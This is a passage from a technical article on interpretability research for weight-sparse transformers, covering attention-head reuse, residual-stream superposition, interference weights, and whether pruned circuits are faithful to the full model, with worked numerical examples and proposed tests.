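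However, redundancy could also explain why Kamath and colleagues had to change many heads. They suspect that later heads compensate when one head stops attending to the name. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. Heads that can each do a job alone are much easier to interpret than heads that are meaningful only together.

By May 2026, Luger and colleagues had no confirmed example of a feature spread across heads in a real language model, though they suspected such features exist. They also doubted whether the toy models capture something real heads do. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* points out that the true features of a language model are unknown, which makes it hard to tell a polysemantic head from one part of a distributed computation.

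### Separating the pattern from the content

A test of whether attention changes a channel's role has to separate the head's attention pattern from the channel's values at each position. If a head gives position i an attention strength aᵢ and the channel's value there is vᵢ, the channel's output is the sum of aᵢvᵢ over all positions. With the attention pattern fixed, this sum is linear in the values, so a researcher can calculate exactly how much each position contributes. Kissane and colleagues use this method to trace the sources of their features.

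Suppose a text creates `current` as a set and `other` as a string, and the value channel is +1 for sets and −1 for strings. When the text later names one variable, the head gives that variable's token 90 per cent of its attention and the other's 10 per cent. The researcher saves both attention patterns and applies each to the original text and to a version with the two types swapped.

| Saved attention pattern | Original types | Types swapped |
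|---|---|---|
| From text that names `current` | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| From text that names `other` | −0.8 | 0.8 |

Changing either the pattern or the types while holding the other fixed reverses the output. All four results fit a single meaning for the channel, "the type of the variable just named in the text", but someone who varied only the pattern or only the types could conclude that the channel has opposite meanings in two contexts.

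As with a single weight, finding real reuse also requires comparing what the delivered value does in each context. The researcher sorts the attended tokens into kinds, such as assignments, comments and brackets, removes the contribution from one kind at a time, and records which predictions change.

Other heads can hide the result by compensating, as they seem to in the "Aunt Sally" example, so it is worth running the test twice, first with their attention patterns free to change and then with them frozen. The texts must have the same length and layout, or a saved pattern will point to the wrong tokens.

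A head can also have a second role that appears only when its preferred token is missing. Suppose one kind of token scores 8 and another scores 4, with nothing else competing. The first gets 98 per cent of the attention if both are present, but the second gets all of it if the first is absent. Luger and colleagues raise such fallbacks as an open question, and note that studying one pair of tokens at a time can't reveal them. A simple test would be to delete the preferred token and see where the head attends instead.

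The constant-query test, which Gao and colleagues ran on the string-closing circuit, is a quick way to check whether the current position affects where a head attends. If holding the query constant barely raises the loss, only the keys determine where the head attends.

The average increase in that circuit, 0.000026 nats per token, does not rule out a second role in rare contexts. If the whole increase came from 1 token in 10,000, it would be 0.26 nats on each of those tokens, enough to reduce the probability of the correct token by about 23 per cent. Reporting the increase separately for strings, comments and other contexts would show whether this happens.

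A negligible increase everywhere would not prove that a channel has one role, because the keys can still cause the head to attend to different kinds of token in different texts. A large increase would not prove reuse either. For example, the layer-6 head in the variable-tracking circuit needs a query that depends on the name, even if its value channels always carry types. In the bracket counter, the averaging head should pass, but the layer-4 head should fail because its query carries the bracket signal.

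### Sparse attention patterns

Weight-sparse training doesn't require attention patterns to be sparse, but some other methods do. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) adds an on-off gate to every pair of positions in a trained model. The query and key determine the probability that the gate is open. Further training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the loss close to its original level.

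In GPT-2, this left 0.22 per cent of the connections between positions active, or fewer than ten per head in a text of 64 tokens. The loss target was 3.50, compared with 3.48 for the original model. In OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, 0.44 per cent remained active. When GPT-2 had to copy a letter from earlier in a sequence, 9 heads, down from 61, accounted for 90 per cent of the behaviour.

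Even with sparse attention, the role of a head or channel can change with context. The gates depend on the queries and keys, so a head can connect different kinds of token in different texts. For example, Draye and colleagues trained a small model to add two-digit numbers, and its second layer attends to the digit needed for a carry only when there is something to carry. This behavior is easy to understand, but it still depends on context.

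Using fewer heads for each task could increase reuse if the same few heads serve many tasks. Draye and colleagues measured how many heads and connections each task needs, but they did not measure whether a head keeps one role across ordinary text. To find out, a researcher could list the heads that matter for each task, count how often the same heads recur across tasks, and run the comparison of sources on the recurring heads.

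Sparse attention patterns would make that comparison much easier. If a head attends to only one position, its output comes from a single token rather than an average that has to be disentangled. The bracket counter in its present form couldn't work with such sparse attention, because it needs to attend to the whole text. Barez and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it requires fine-tuning an already trained model. Draye and colleagues suggest combining sparse attention with sparse weights, which would limit both the connections to a channel and the number of positions it can read from at once.

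## Checking the residual stream and the sum over layers

The residual stream is the largest gap in the sparsity constraint on Gao and colleagues' transformers. The training rules keep each read and each write sparse but don't limit the total that builds up in a channel. In an eight-layer model, each channel has 17 possible sources: the token embedding, eight attention layers and eight layers of neurons. A channel can therefore mean one thing in an early layer and another in a late one, or hold a total that no single layer wrote.

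### One total from many writers

As Shi and colleagues point out, a written value stays in the running sum until a later layer cancels it. Suppose layer 1 adds 1 to a channel inside strings, and layer 5 adds 2 to the same channel on loop variables. If layer 5 also subtracts 1 inside strings, later layers read only the new signal. Each reader is in a fixed layer, so the two meanings never interfere. Gao and colleagues already allow for this by treating reads of the same channel in layers 2 and 6 as separate nodes. A label that fits the channel in one layer may therefore be wrong in another.

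A neuron can clear a channel by reading it and writing the negative back, which takes two extra weights for positive values and a second neuron for negative ones. If no neuron clears the channel, late readers receive 1 inside strings, 2 on loop variables and 3 when both apply. A reader could still tell these cases apart because the strengths are fixed. If the strengths varied, the ranges would overlap and the reader would need the context.

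Several small writes to a channel can also jointly represent a condition that none of them represents alone. If four neurons each add 0.3 to a channel, and a later neuron responds only when the total is above 1, the later neuron responds only when all four are active, meaning that all four of their conditions hold. A researcher could label every write correctly and still miss this combined condition.

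Drori's *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* gives some indirect evidence of such sums. Pruning makes the residual stream smaller, so the normalisation before the output layer scales up whatever remains. Suppose 40 nodes in the full model each write 0.05 towards the right answer, for a total of 2, and a pruned circuit keeps 8 of them, for a total of 0.4. If pruning also makes the whole stream five times smaller, the output layer receives the same signal as before. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. We would expect this if many nodes each contribute a little to the answer, but it doesn't show that their contributions meet in a single channel.

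### How often two neurons share a channel

The case for sparse weights is that most pairs of neurons have no channel in common. Suppose one neuron writes to 4 of 2,048 channels and a neuron in a later layer reads from 4, all chosen at random. The chance that they share at least one channel is about 16/2,048, or 0.8 per cent. In a dense model, every neuron reads from and writes to every channel, so every such pair interacts.

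Even 0.8 per cent can be a lot of connections. If each layer had 8,192 neurons, a neuron would share a channel with about 64 neurons in each earlier layer.

Connections in real networks aren't assigned to channels at random, and the training rule doesn't limit how many of the weights it keeps can belong to one channel. A few busy channels can undo most of the separation. If a fifth of the writers and a fifth of the readers use the same channel, that channel alone connects 4 per cent of all pairs, five times as many as 2,048 evenly used channels do together. Ten channels that busy would take up half of each neuron's reads and writes and connect at least a third of all pairs.

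Channels can have many connections outside the circuit they belong to. The six main channels in the bracket-counting circuit have about 47 edges each to the rest of the network. The four main components of the string-closing circuit, which comes from a different model, have about 10 each.

The comparison with dense models also needs correcting, because most interactions in a dense model are weak. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, studied four sizes of GPT-2 and a small Qwen model. For each neuron, they kept the real values of the most influential earlier neurons and attention outputs and replaced the others with their averages. In most layers, keeping only 5 per cent of the inputs still separated active from inactive cases well, with a randomly chosen active case ranking above a randomly chosen inactive one more than 90 per cent of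 the time.

Applying this to all layers at once was harder, because small errors accumulate. Choosing inputs separately for each neuron was no longer much better than ordinary pruning at 5 to 25 per cent of inputs, depending on the model. These percentages are upper limits, since a better selection method might need fewer inputs. It is therefore fairer to compare 0.8 per cent of pairs in an evenly used sparse network with perhaps 5 to 25 per cent in a dense one. A sparse network with ten very busy channels could lose this advantage altogether.

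### Connections that no one would design

When neurons share channels, the network has connections it doesn't need. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains this as a consequence of superposition. If the features in two layers overlap, the connections between those layers must overlap too.

The earlier example of three features in two dimensions shows how. Writing the features into the layer and reading them out again gives nine virtual weights, one for each pair of an input feature and an output feature:

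| | Read 1 | Read 2 | Read 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Write 1** | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| **Write 2** | −½ | 1 | −½ |
| **Write 3** | −½ | −½ | 1 |

If the network only has to pass each feature on, it needs just the three weights on the diagonal. The other six are interference weights, which the network can't remove without a third dimension.

Olah and colleagues trained a larger version with 100 features in 20 dimensions, which has 100 useful virtual weights and 9,900 interference weights. When they trained it twice from different random starts, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other.

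An interference weight can mean either the difference between a model's actual weight and the weight it would have with unlimited capacity, or a whole weight that doesn't reduce the loss. The second definition is easier to test in a trained model, because a researcher can remove the weight and check whether the loss increases.

In a second toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated task, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size. A third toy model had two sets of 100 features that never occurred together. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within them, and some were very large and negative. This fits reuse across contexts, because a bad connection between two contexts does no harm unless the contexts occur together. Olah and colleagues call all of these results very preliminary.

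A year later, Anthropic researchers found such weights in a trained language model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* studied a dense one-layer transformer with 256 residual channels and 2.9 million parameters. The researchers replaced its neurons with 4,096 features that were easier to interpret, which a separate network had learned. They then calculated all of the approximately 331 million virtual weights between the model's tokens, positions, features and outputs.

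In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight leading directly from "IN" to an output raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model lower that score enough that the weight has little effect on the prediction, and any effect it does have makes the prediction worse.

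The researchers estimated how much each virtual weight changes the model's predictions, and removed those with the smallest effects. Removing 70 per cent of the virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 per cent raised it by less than 0.1. Removing 99 per cent, which leaves about as many weights as the original model has parameters, did serious damage.

In a random sample, about 2.4 per cent of the virtual weights accounted for 90 per cent of the total benefit. But 47.6 per cent helped at least slightly on average, so a complete account of this one-layer model would still involve tens of millions of weights. The harmful weights in the sample did only about 8 per cent as much harm as the helpful ones did good. Interference therefore does this model little harm, but it can badly mislead someone who reads the largest weights as a description of what the model has learned.

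### Whether sparse weights rule out interference

Leo Gao argues in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that sparse weights leave no interference weights. This argument is sound provided that each neuron or residual channel counts as one feature.

The condition is hardest to satisfy in a channel with many writers. Suppose 30 neurons write to a channel and 40 later neurons read it. They have 70 nonzero weights but form 1,200 writer-reader pairs. If the channel has one meaning, we don't need to consider the pairs, because all 30 writers write the same feature and all 40 readers use it.

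Now suppose that 15 of the writers are active in strings and 15 in comments, and that 20 of the readers are useful in each context. Then 600 of the pairs are useful and the other 600 are interference, although the 70 weights look just as sparse as before. The network can't adjust the pairs separately, because changing a writer's output weight changes its effect on all 40 readers.

The argument assumes that each channel has one meaning, so it can't be used to test whether that is true. It does rule out interference between neurons that share no channel, and more than 99 per cent of pairs would share none in an evenly used network. This makes interference much easier to look for than in a dense model.

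Researchers could test this directly by applying Anthropic's measurement to these shared channels. They would subtract one writer's contribution from what one reader receives, leave every other reader alone, and record the change in loss separately for strings, comments and other contexts. If the channel has one meaning, few writer-reader pairs should be clearly harmful in any context. Nobody seems to have published this measurement for a weight-sparse transformer. Measuring every pair would take a lot of compute, but a sample from the busiest channels would be informative.

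Another option is to limit the virtual weights themselves. In *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, jacobcd52 trained a replacement for parts of Pythia 70M in which each feature could depend on only a small set of earlier features. The motivation was that standard methods allow many weak connections to add up to a large effect.

Many features and connections looked interpretable, but some features had several meanings, and the replacement reproduced the original model's activations rather poorly. One feature, for capitalised words after "of", had 169 connections. Most led to features for "of" in different contexts, where a single feature for "of" would have been enough. Having many connections therefore doesn't prove that a feature has several meanings, and the same applies to busy channels in sparse models.

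### Two channels under test

Gao and colleagues tested one case of two layers writing to the same channel. In the bracket-counting circuit, attention layers 2 and 3 both write to channel 1249. Layer 3 might repeat what layer 2 wrote, or it might write something unrelated.

The same question applies to dense models. Shi and colleagues discuss results from crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that cover several layers at once. Some crosscoder features are present in most layers, and their directions change gradually with depth. Several layers may form such a feature jointly, or one layer may form it and later layers amplify it.

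In channel 1249, the layer-3 write seems mostly to amplify the layer-2 write. The two writes are highly correlated, both on the bracket task and across the pretraining text. Gao and colleagues replaced the layer-3 write with a linear function of the layer-2 write and measured the loss on pretraining text. They compared that loss with the loss when the layer-3 write was set to zero.

Channel 1079 signals that a list is nested. An attention head in layer 4 writes to it, and the final layer of neurons uses it to compute the answer. To test whether these neurons do anything more than amplify the signal, the researchers replaced their output with a linear substitute.

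| Channel | What they replaced | Extra loss with the linear replacement | Extra loss with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1249 | The write from attention layer 3 | 0.0007 nats | 0.004 nats |
| 1079 | The output of the final neuron layer | 0.000058 nats | 0.000269 nats |

In both cases, the linear replacement avoided roughly four-fifths of the damage. Gao and colleagues conclude that channel 1249 is unlikely to be in superposition across layers. They also found that one layer-3 head does essentially the same computation as the layer-2 head, and another copies the value that layer 2 wrote. This is better evidence than the loss figures because it explains why the writes agree.

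The remaining fifth could still include a second meaning. For channel 1249, the extra loss of 0.0007 nats is small compared with 0.004, but it is 27 times the loss added by holding the query constant in the string-closing circuit. If it all came from 1 per cent of tokens, it would average 0.07 nats on those tokens. The extra loss could also come from a harmless curve in the relation between the two writes, which a straight line can't fit. Measuring the loss separately for different kinds of text would help distinguish these explanations.

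Setting a write to zero is also a fairly generous comparison. If the layer-3 write is usually positive, setting it to zero shifts the channel on every token. A linear function with a constant term would correct that shift even if it did not use layer 2. Comparing against the average write instead would show how much of the improvement comes from layer 2.

### What rescaling can hide

Gao and colleagues ran these tests because they had simplified the circuit by hand, removing the layer-3 write and multiplying the layer-2 write by a constant to compensate. They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition if researchers use it freely.

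Suppose layer 2 writes a to a residual stream channel, and layer 3 adds 2a + d, where d is an unrelated signal that occurs only in comments. The channel then holds 3a + d. On a task without comments, d is always 0, so a researcher can remove the layer-3 write and triple the layer-2 write. The resulting circuit is smaller and still exact on the task, but it no longer shows that the channel also carries d.

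A high correlation between the two writes is not enough to rule this out. If a has a variance of 1, and d is unrelated to a and equals 2 on 1 per cent of tokens, the two writes have a correlation of 0.995 across all text. Yet on the tokens where d is present, it is twice the standard deviation of a. It therefore matters that Gao and colleagues measured the loss on pretraining text as well as on the task. It also matters that they measured an average, which can hide a large effect on rare tokens.

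### Concepts smeared over a few nodes

We can't infer much about other channels from two clean ones in a single circuit. As mentioned earlier, in circuits for harder tasks, concepts are often still spread across several nodes that also serve other functions. This is ordinary superposition, and it persists in networks that were meant to discourage it.

Gao and colleagues offer two explanations. A little superposition across small groups of nodes may be fundamentally better for the model than giving each concept its own node. Or the models may be too narrow: they have thousands of channels, while sparse autoencoders often have millions of features. In that case, wider models would solve the problem.

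Small groups of channels can represent many features with limited interference. We can choose 262,144 groups of four from 2,048 channels so that no two groups share more than one channel. Suppose each feature uses one group, with a strength of ½ in each of its four channels. A unit that reads a group with matching weights receives 1 from its own feature and ¼ from any other feature that shares a channel with it. A threshold of ½ would block that interference as long as only one or two such features were on at once.

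Each channel would then belong to 512 groups, so no channel would have a single meaning. The weight limit would stop the network from using all of the groups. Each feature would need eight weights for one writer and one reader, so the 0.9 million nonzero weights of the sparsest models could support at most about 110,000 features, even if they did nothing else. That is still more than 50 times the number of channels, so smearing is possible with sparse weights, although it uses more of them.

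Smearing also affects the tests on single units. In this example, removing one channel takes away only a quarter of the feature's signal, and the reader may still respond. A researcher would see a small effect on many unrelated features and might dismiss the channel as noise. Removing all four channels would show that the group matters, but it would also take a quarter of the signal from every other feature that uses one of them. To find out what the group stands for, the researcher has to follow the writers and readers that use all four.

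### Listing writers and readers

To check a residual channel fully, a researcher first lists every component that writes to it or reads from it. In a dense model this list would contain the whole network, but in a sparse model it includes only the components with nonzero weights attached to the channel. OpenAI has released the model behind the bracket-counting circuit as *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* (about 0.4 billion parameters, including the zeros), so anyone can make these lists for channels 1249 and 1079.

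The next step is to find out which writers matter to which readers. Knittel and Pfister use a score that works for this:

score = (virtual weight)² × variance of the writer's activation

They divide the activation by the normalisation scale before taking the variance. If two neurons share only one channel, the virtual weight is the writer's output weight times the reader's input weight. The largest weight is not always the most important. A writer with a virtual weight of 0.5 and a variance of 4 scores 1, while one with a virtual weight of 2 and a variance of 0.01 scores 0.04.

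To find reuse, a researcher should calculate the score separately for each kind of text, because a writer that gives the channel a second meaning in one kind can still have a low score over all text. Suppose a writer with a virtual weight of 1 has an activation of 3 on one token in 1,000, always in comments, and is otherwise off. Its score over all text is 0.009, which would put it near the bottom of the list. If comments make up 1 per cent of the text, the writer is active on a tenth of comment tokens, and its score within comments is 0.81.

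The third step is to compare what the channel means after each layer. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Sparsity* has pages for the released model's residual stream at different layers, so a researcher can look up the same channel at several depths. It is better to look at what each layer writes as well as the running total, because the total changes slowly. If a channel has a variance of 1 and a later layer adds something unrelated with a variance of 0.25, the totals before and after still have a correlation of 0.89, so they would activate on many of the same passages.

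But judging each write alone can also mislead. In Anthropic's one-layer model, a feature that responds to new lines has strong connections from token positions. Information about position also reaches it through attention, with almost exactly the opposite effect, so the two contributions add up to a nearly constant value. Someone who looked at only one path would think the feature depends on position, so components whose writes cancel like this need to be labelled together.

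The researcher then extends the test that Gao and colleagues ran on channel 1249 to all the writers. For each later write, the researcher fits a simple function of the earlier writes on one sample of text, substitutes its output for the write on another sample, and compares the loss with the loss from substituting an average write. The function should allow for a curve, since a later layer may turn a gradual signal into a yes-or-no signal without changing what it is about. If the replacement works in every context, the later write is redundant.

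If this check fails, the channel may still have one meaning. Suppose one layer raises a channel at opening double quotes, and a later layer raises it at opening single quotes. Neither write is a function of the other, but both indicate an opening quote.

The last step is therefore to remove one writer's contribution from one reader at a time and compare the effects on the model's predictions. If early readers depend only on the first write and late readers only on the second, the channel changes meaning with depth. A network may be able to do this fairly easily. Knittel and Pfister found that neurons in dense models get a disproportionate share of their important inputs from the layers just before them, so old values in a channel may often matter little to late readers. It would be strong evidence of hidden superposition if the same reader depended on unrelated writers in different contexts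 and later layers used its output differently in each.

During this step, the researcher should hold fixed both the normalisation scale and the set of channels AbsTopK lets through. Otherwise, removing one large write scales up every other channel the reader receives, and may let through a channel the model had set to zero. The change in predictions would then come partly from channels the researcher did not mean to test.

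## Checking that pruning has not changed what units do

Researchers usually decide which units to label by pruning the network, freezing most of it and keeping the few nodes that one task needs. The labels then describe units in the pruned network, where each unit has fewer working inputs than in the full one. Pruning can remove a unit's second meaning or give it a meaning it never had in the full network, so a circuit can look clean because pruning changed what its units do.

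### How the pruning works

Gao and colleagues attach an on-off switch to every node, controlled by a number between −1 and 1. If the number is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise its activation stays frozen at its average over the pretraining text. Each switch has the same setting at every token of every prompt.

A sudden step from off to on has no useful slope for gradient descent, so the training borrows the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve. It adjusts the numbers to minimise

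task loss + c × number of nodes kept

At the starting value of c, 0.0001, dropping 100 nodes offsets up to 0.01 of extra task loss. A final search finds the number of nodes at which the circuit just reaches a task loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86 per cent for the correct answer. The researchers ran pruning 256 times for each pair of model and task to tune the settings. The resulting circuits were much smaller than those they got by ranking nodes by their estimated effect on the task loss.

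Pruned models are often badly calibrated, so the researchers also fit a scale and a shift to the output scores. This can greatly lower a weak circuit's loss. Suppose a circuit scores the right answer only 0.2 higher than the one alternative, which gives the right answer a probability of 55 per cent and a loss of 0.60. Multiplying the scores by ten raises the probability to 88 per cent and lowers the loss to 0.13, which is low enough for the circuit to pass. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this step is principled.

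### What freezing can hide

Suppose unit A responds to nested lists through one input and to something unrelated in comments through another. The second input is useless for a task about lists, so pruning freezes it. If a researcher later runs the pruned network on comments, A will appear to have only one meaning, although it has two in the full network.

Freezing can also remove the context signal that gives a reused unit its meaning. Take the earlier gate, ReLU(u + c − 1), and a task in which the context unit c is always on. Whether pruning can drop c depends on the value that replaces it:

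| Frozen value of c | Gate's output when u = 1 | Can pruning drop c? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | No |
| Average over all text, with c on for 3% of tokens | 0.03 | Probably not |
| Average over all text, with c on for 90% of tokens | 0.9 | Yes |
| Average over the task's own prompts | 1 | Yes |

If pruning drops c, the circuit shows u feeding directly into the gate, as though u had the same meaning in every context. Gao and colleagues average over all their pretraining text, so their method is most likely to hide gates that depend on a common context, such as ordinary code outside comments. If pruning keeps c, c looks like a constant because it is on for every prompt in the task, so any constant node in a circuit is worth checking on other text.

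Researchers have long known that such choices matter. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* re-examined three published circuits and found that their measured faithfulness (how well a circuit matches the full model's behavior) depended heavily on the details of the ablation. Two of the three were much less faithful than reported. In the comments on the post, a reader pointed out that "mean ablation" is fully defined only when you specify which text the mean comes from.

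*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes freezing each component at whatever constant gives the lowest loss, which produces smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier methods. But choosing the constants this way also makes it easier for pruning to compensate for errors in a circuit.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, gives a more extreme example. One circuit recovered 85 per cent of the difference between refusing and complying with a request under a gentle form of patching, but pushed the model towards complying under a harsher ablation. A faithfulness score that cannot go below zero would not have shown this reversal.

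### Drori's replication

The most direct test of pruning in weight-sparse transformers is Jacob Drori's *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (February 2026). Drori trained four two-layer models on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. One was dense, with 128 residual channels. The other three had 1,024 to 4,096 channels and kept between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 of their weights.

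Drori pruned them for three tasks. The first was to continue a sentence such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". The second was to complete "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". The third was to end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on both pronoun tasks, at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. This mostly supports the 16-fold difference that Gao and colleagues reported, although Drori counted nodes rather than edges and did not give the models equal numbers of nonzero weights.

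Drori's circuits also looked interpretable. Setting removed nodes to zero usually gave much smaller circuits than setting them to their average, so Drori switched to zero ablation for the rest of the project, a change that matters for everything that follows. In a reply to the post, another researcher was surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite.

#### A circuit for a nonsense task

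Drori then changed the answers to the first task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. No sensible model of English would continue the sentences this way. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the altered answers more than 95 per cent of the time. The original task needed about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss.

The threefold difference is some evidence that the real circuit reflects what the model learned. But a small circuit with low loss isn't enough to show this, because pruning can choose from so many circuits. A model with 10,000 nodes would have about 3 × 10³³ possible sets of 10 nodes, while the task used only ten names, which gives 1,024 ways to assign one of two answers to each name. Most sets of nodes do nothing useful, but pruning has to find only one that works.

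Earlier studies that Drori cites found that masking alone can make a network with random weights perform well on vision tasks. One reply to the post objected that finding a usable screw among enough random pieces of metal wouldn't prove that a screw's shape tells us nothing about its purpose. That is fair, but it means that a researcher needs other evidence that the original network used the units the way the pruned network does.

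#### A missing attention pattern

In the full model, one attention head in the second layer attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit for the first task keeps value channels from this head but none of its queries or keys, so the head attends equally to every token. This works because those value channels are active on names and nearly inactive elsewhere, so the average over all tokens contains little except the name's gender.

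A prompt with one male and one female name would show how the pruned circuit differs from the original model. If the male name gives a value of −1 and the female name gives +1, equal attention to both produces zero, whereas selective attention could still pick out the right name. The pruned circuit has lost this selective attention, which could also change a channel's role between contexts.

#### Nodes that mean something else after pruning

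Drori compared the activations of three nodes before and after pruning:

| Node | In the pruned model | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 1651, layer 0 | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| 244, layer 1 attention output | Positive if the first name is female, negative if it is male | At the last token, doesn't depend on the first name |
| 1455, layer 1 neuron-layer output | Negative on questions, about zero elsewhere | Doesn't distinguish questions at the last token |

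Node 1651 may be the least serious case. Suppose the node computes n − f, where n is 1 on any name and f is 1 on female names, so its value is 1 on male names and 0 on female ones. If pruning sets n to zero, the node computes −f, which is 0 on male names and −1 on female ones. The node still separates the genders equally well, but its label has changed from "male name" to "female name". This explanation is a guess, since Drori doesn't trace the cause.

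The other two nodes are more worrying, because they seem to do things in the pruned model that they can't do in the full model. In the pruned model, node 244 appears to detect the gender of the first name and suppress "him", but in the full model its activation doesn't contain the name's gender where the prediction occurs. A researcher who labelled this node from the pruned circuit would be wrong about what it does in the full network, even on this task. None of the three cases shows that a node has several meanings in the full network, but each shows that a clean label from a pruned circuit isn't evidence that the node has only one.

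#### The right answer for a different reason

During pruning, the two names in each prompt for the second task always had opposite genders. Two rules therefore gave the same answer: use the pronoun for the first name's gender, or use the pronoun for the opposite of the second name's gender. For a prompt such as "when rita was at the house, mia hugged", the first rule gives "her" and the second gives "him".

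The full model with 3,072 channels gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender ones, so it must mostly follow the first rule. The slightly lower probability on same-gender prompts might mean that the model also follows the second rule to a small extent, or just that those prompts are harder.

Drori pruned this model 100 times, changing only the random starting switches and the order of the data. In 77 runs the loss fell below 0.15. Many of those 77 circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, which means they had found only the second rule. A researcher who had pruned only once could therefore have reported either rule with equal confidence.

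#### Freezing the normalisation scale

Circuits have to be much larger when the normalisation scales are fixed at their values in the full model. Drori also tested these larger circuits on same-gender prompts. They did better than the ordinary circuits in the model with 3,072 channels, but worse in the model with 1,024.

Drori was surprised by this, and still thinks fixing the scales is right in principle. The difference might also be due to luck, because Drori tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and reused them for all 100 runs. Fixing the scales removes one way for a circuit to do well on the task without matching the original model, but it doesn't ensure that the circuit is faithful.

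#### What follows for sparse networks

Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed and says the results have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is promising. In hindsight, Drori thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though they would have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. The troubling examples show that the circuits of Gao and colleagues need the same checks, but because the examples all used zero ablation, they aren't direct evidence that those circuits have the same faults.

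Drori also tried to measure faithfulness directly, by finding the 20 nodes whose removal most damages performance on the task and counting how many are in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. But the missing nodes often seemed to be the bias-like ones mentioned earlier, which may only keep other activations in their normal range, so Drori doesn't fully trust this measure either.

### The case for mean ablation

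Gao and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. They accept that mean ablation, which freezes nodes at their average, can put a network in a state it would never normally reach. But they argue that this matters only if the circuit depends on the frozen nodes, and that an unnatural state should harm performance much more often than help it. If so, mean ablation would make circuits look larger than they are.

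This is probably true of an ablation chosen at random, but pruning searches for a set of frozen nodes that makes the task loss low, so it will find the rare combinations that help. Drori's nonsense task is a clear example, at least with zero ablation.

Gao and colleagues also point to the reverse test mentioned earlier, in which removing only the circuit ruined performance on the task. This is good evidence that the circuit contains nodes the task needs. It is weaker evidence about what those nodes do, because removing a node removes everything it does, including any role that pruning has hidden. A node could also be necessary merely because it keeps other activations in their normal range.

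### Swapping in activations from other inputs

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) sets the stricter standard. Redwood argues that saying a node doesn't matter means its activation carries no information the task uses. The network may still rely on the activation having its usual range of values. The natural test is therefore to replace the activation with one from a randomly chosen input, which keeps the usual range but breaks any link with the correct answer.

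Causal scrubbing applies this idea to a complete explanation. In Redwood's example, each input contains three numbers. According to the explanation, node A computes whether the first number is above 3, node B computes whether the second is, node D computes whether at least one of them is, and node C is irrelevant.

If this is right, A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both. C's activation should be replaceable with its activation on any other input. The second and third numbers shouldn't affect A, so they can be replaced with random values too. The algorithm works backwards from the output, makes all the permitted swaps at once, and repeats this for many inputs. If the average loss rises, the explanation is incomplete or contains an error.

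The circuits of Gao and colleagues pass the first kind of swap only on some tasks. In early experiments, a test that replaced irrelevant nodes with random activations was also much harder to pass than one that froze them at their average. The researchers consider the loss of rigour from using the average "not so bad", but say some version of causal scrubbing will eventually be necessary.

Context-dependent reuse would produce this kind of failure. Suppose a unit in a string circuit has 20 other inputs, each active on 3 per cent of tokens, in contexts unrelated to strings. Freezing an input at its average adds a constant of 0.03. If each input is instead drawn independently from ordinary text, at least one is active 46 per cent of the time, and the unit then responds to something unrelated to strings.

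Ordinary interference would also make the test fail, so a failure alone doesn't prove reuse. A researcher could record which texts supplied the harmful activations. If most of the damage came from comments, for example, the researcher would then check what the affected units do in comments.

### Letting an adversary choose what to remove

In a reply to Drori's post, a researcher working on parameter decomposition described similar problems. Pruning can exploit nodes that normally cancel each other by removing one and keeping the other. The researcher suggested a different remedy, which is to choose the nodes to keep and then have a second, adversarial optimiser select which of the other nodes to remove so that the loss is as high as possible.

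Suppose three nodes add 4, −4 and 1 to the score for the correct answer, so the full network's score is 1. Pruning can keep only the first node and raise the score to 4. If the other two nodes are restored at random strengths between zero and full, the score averages 2.5 and is never negative. If an adversary restores only the second node, the score falls to zero. An adversary can therefore find a problem that restoring nodes at random strengths misses.

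Bushnaq and colleagues applied this test to the components of their dense model. On the prompt "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They extracted one circuit without an adversary and another with one:

| Components in the circuit | All others removed | Others at random strengths | Adversary chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

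The six-component circuit is easy to explain. One path carries forward the information that "princess" is female, and another detects a verb that a pronoun may follow. The circuit still works when "lady" replaces "princess", but it fails completely against the adversary because it leaves out the parts that suppress other predictions. A 14-component circuit extracted with random removal alone failed just as badly.

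One of the six components also appears to be polysemantic. It is active on female names and words associated with women, but also in various other contexts, including scientific ones. A reader who saw only the princess circuit would have no reason to suspect this.

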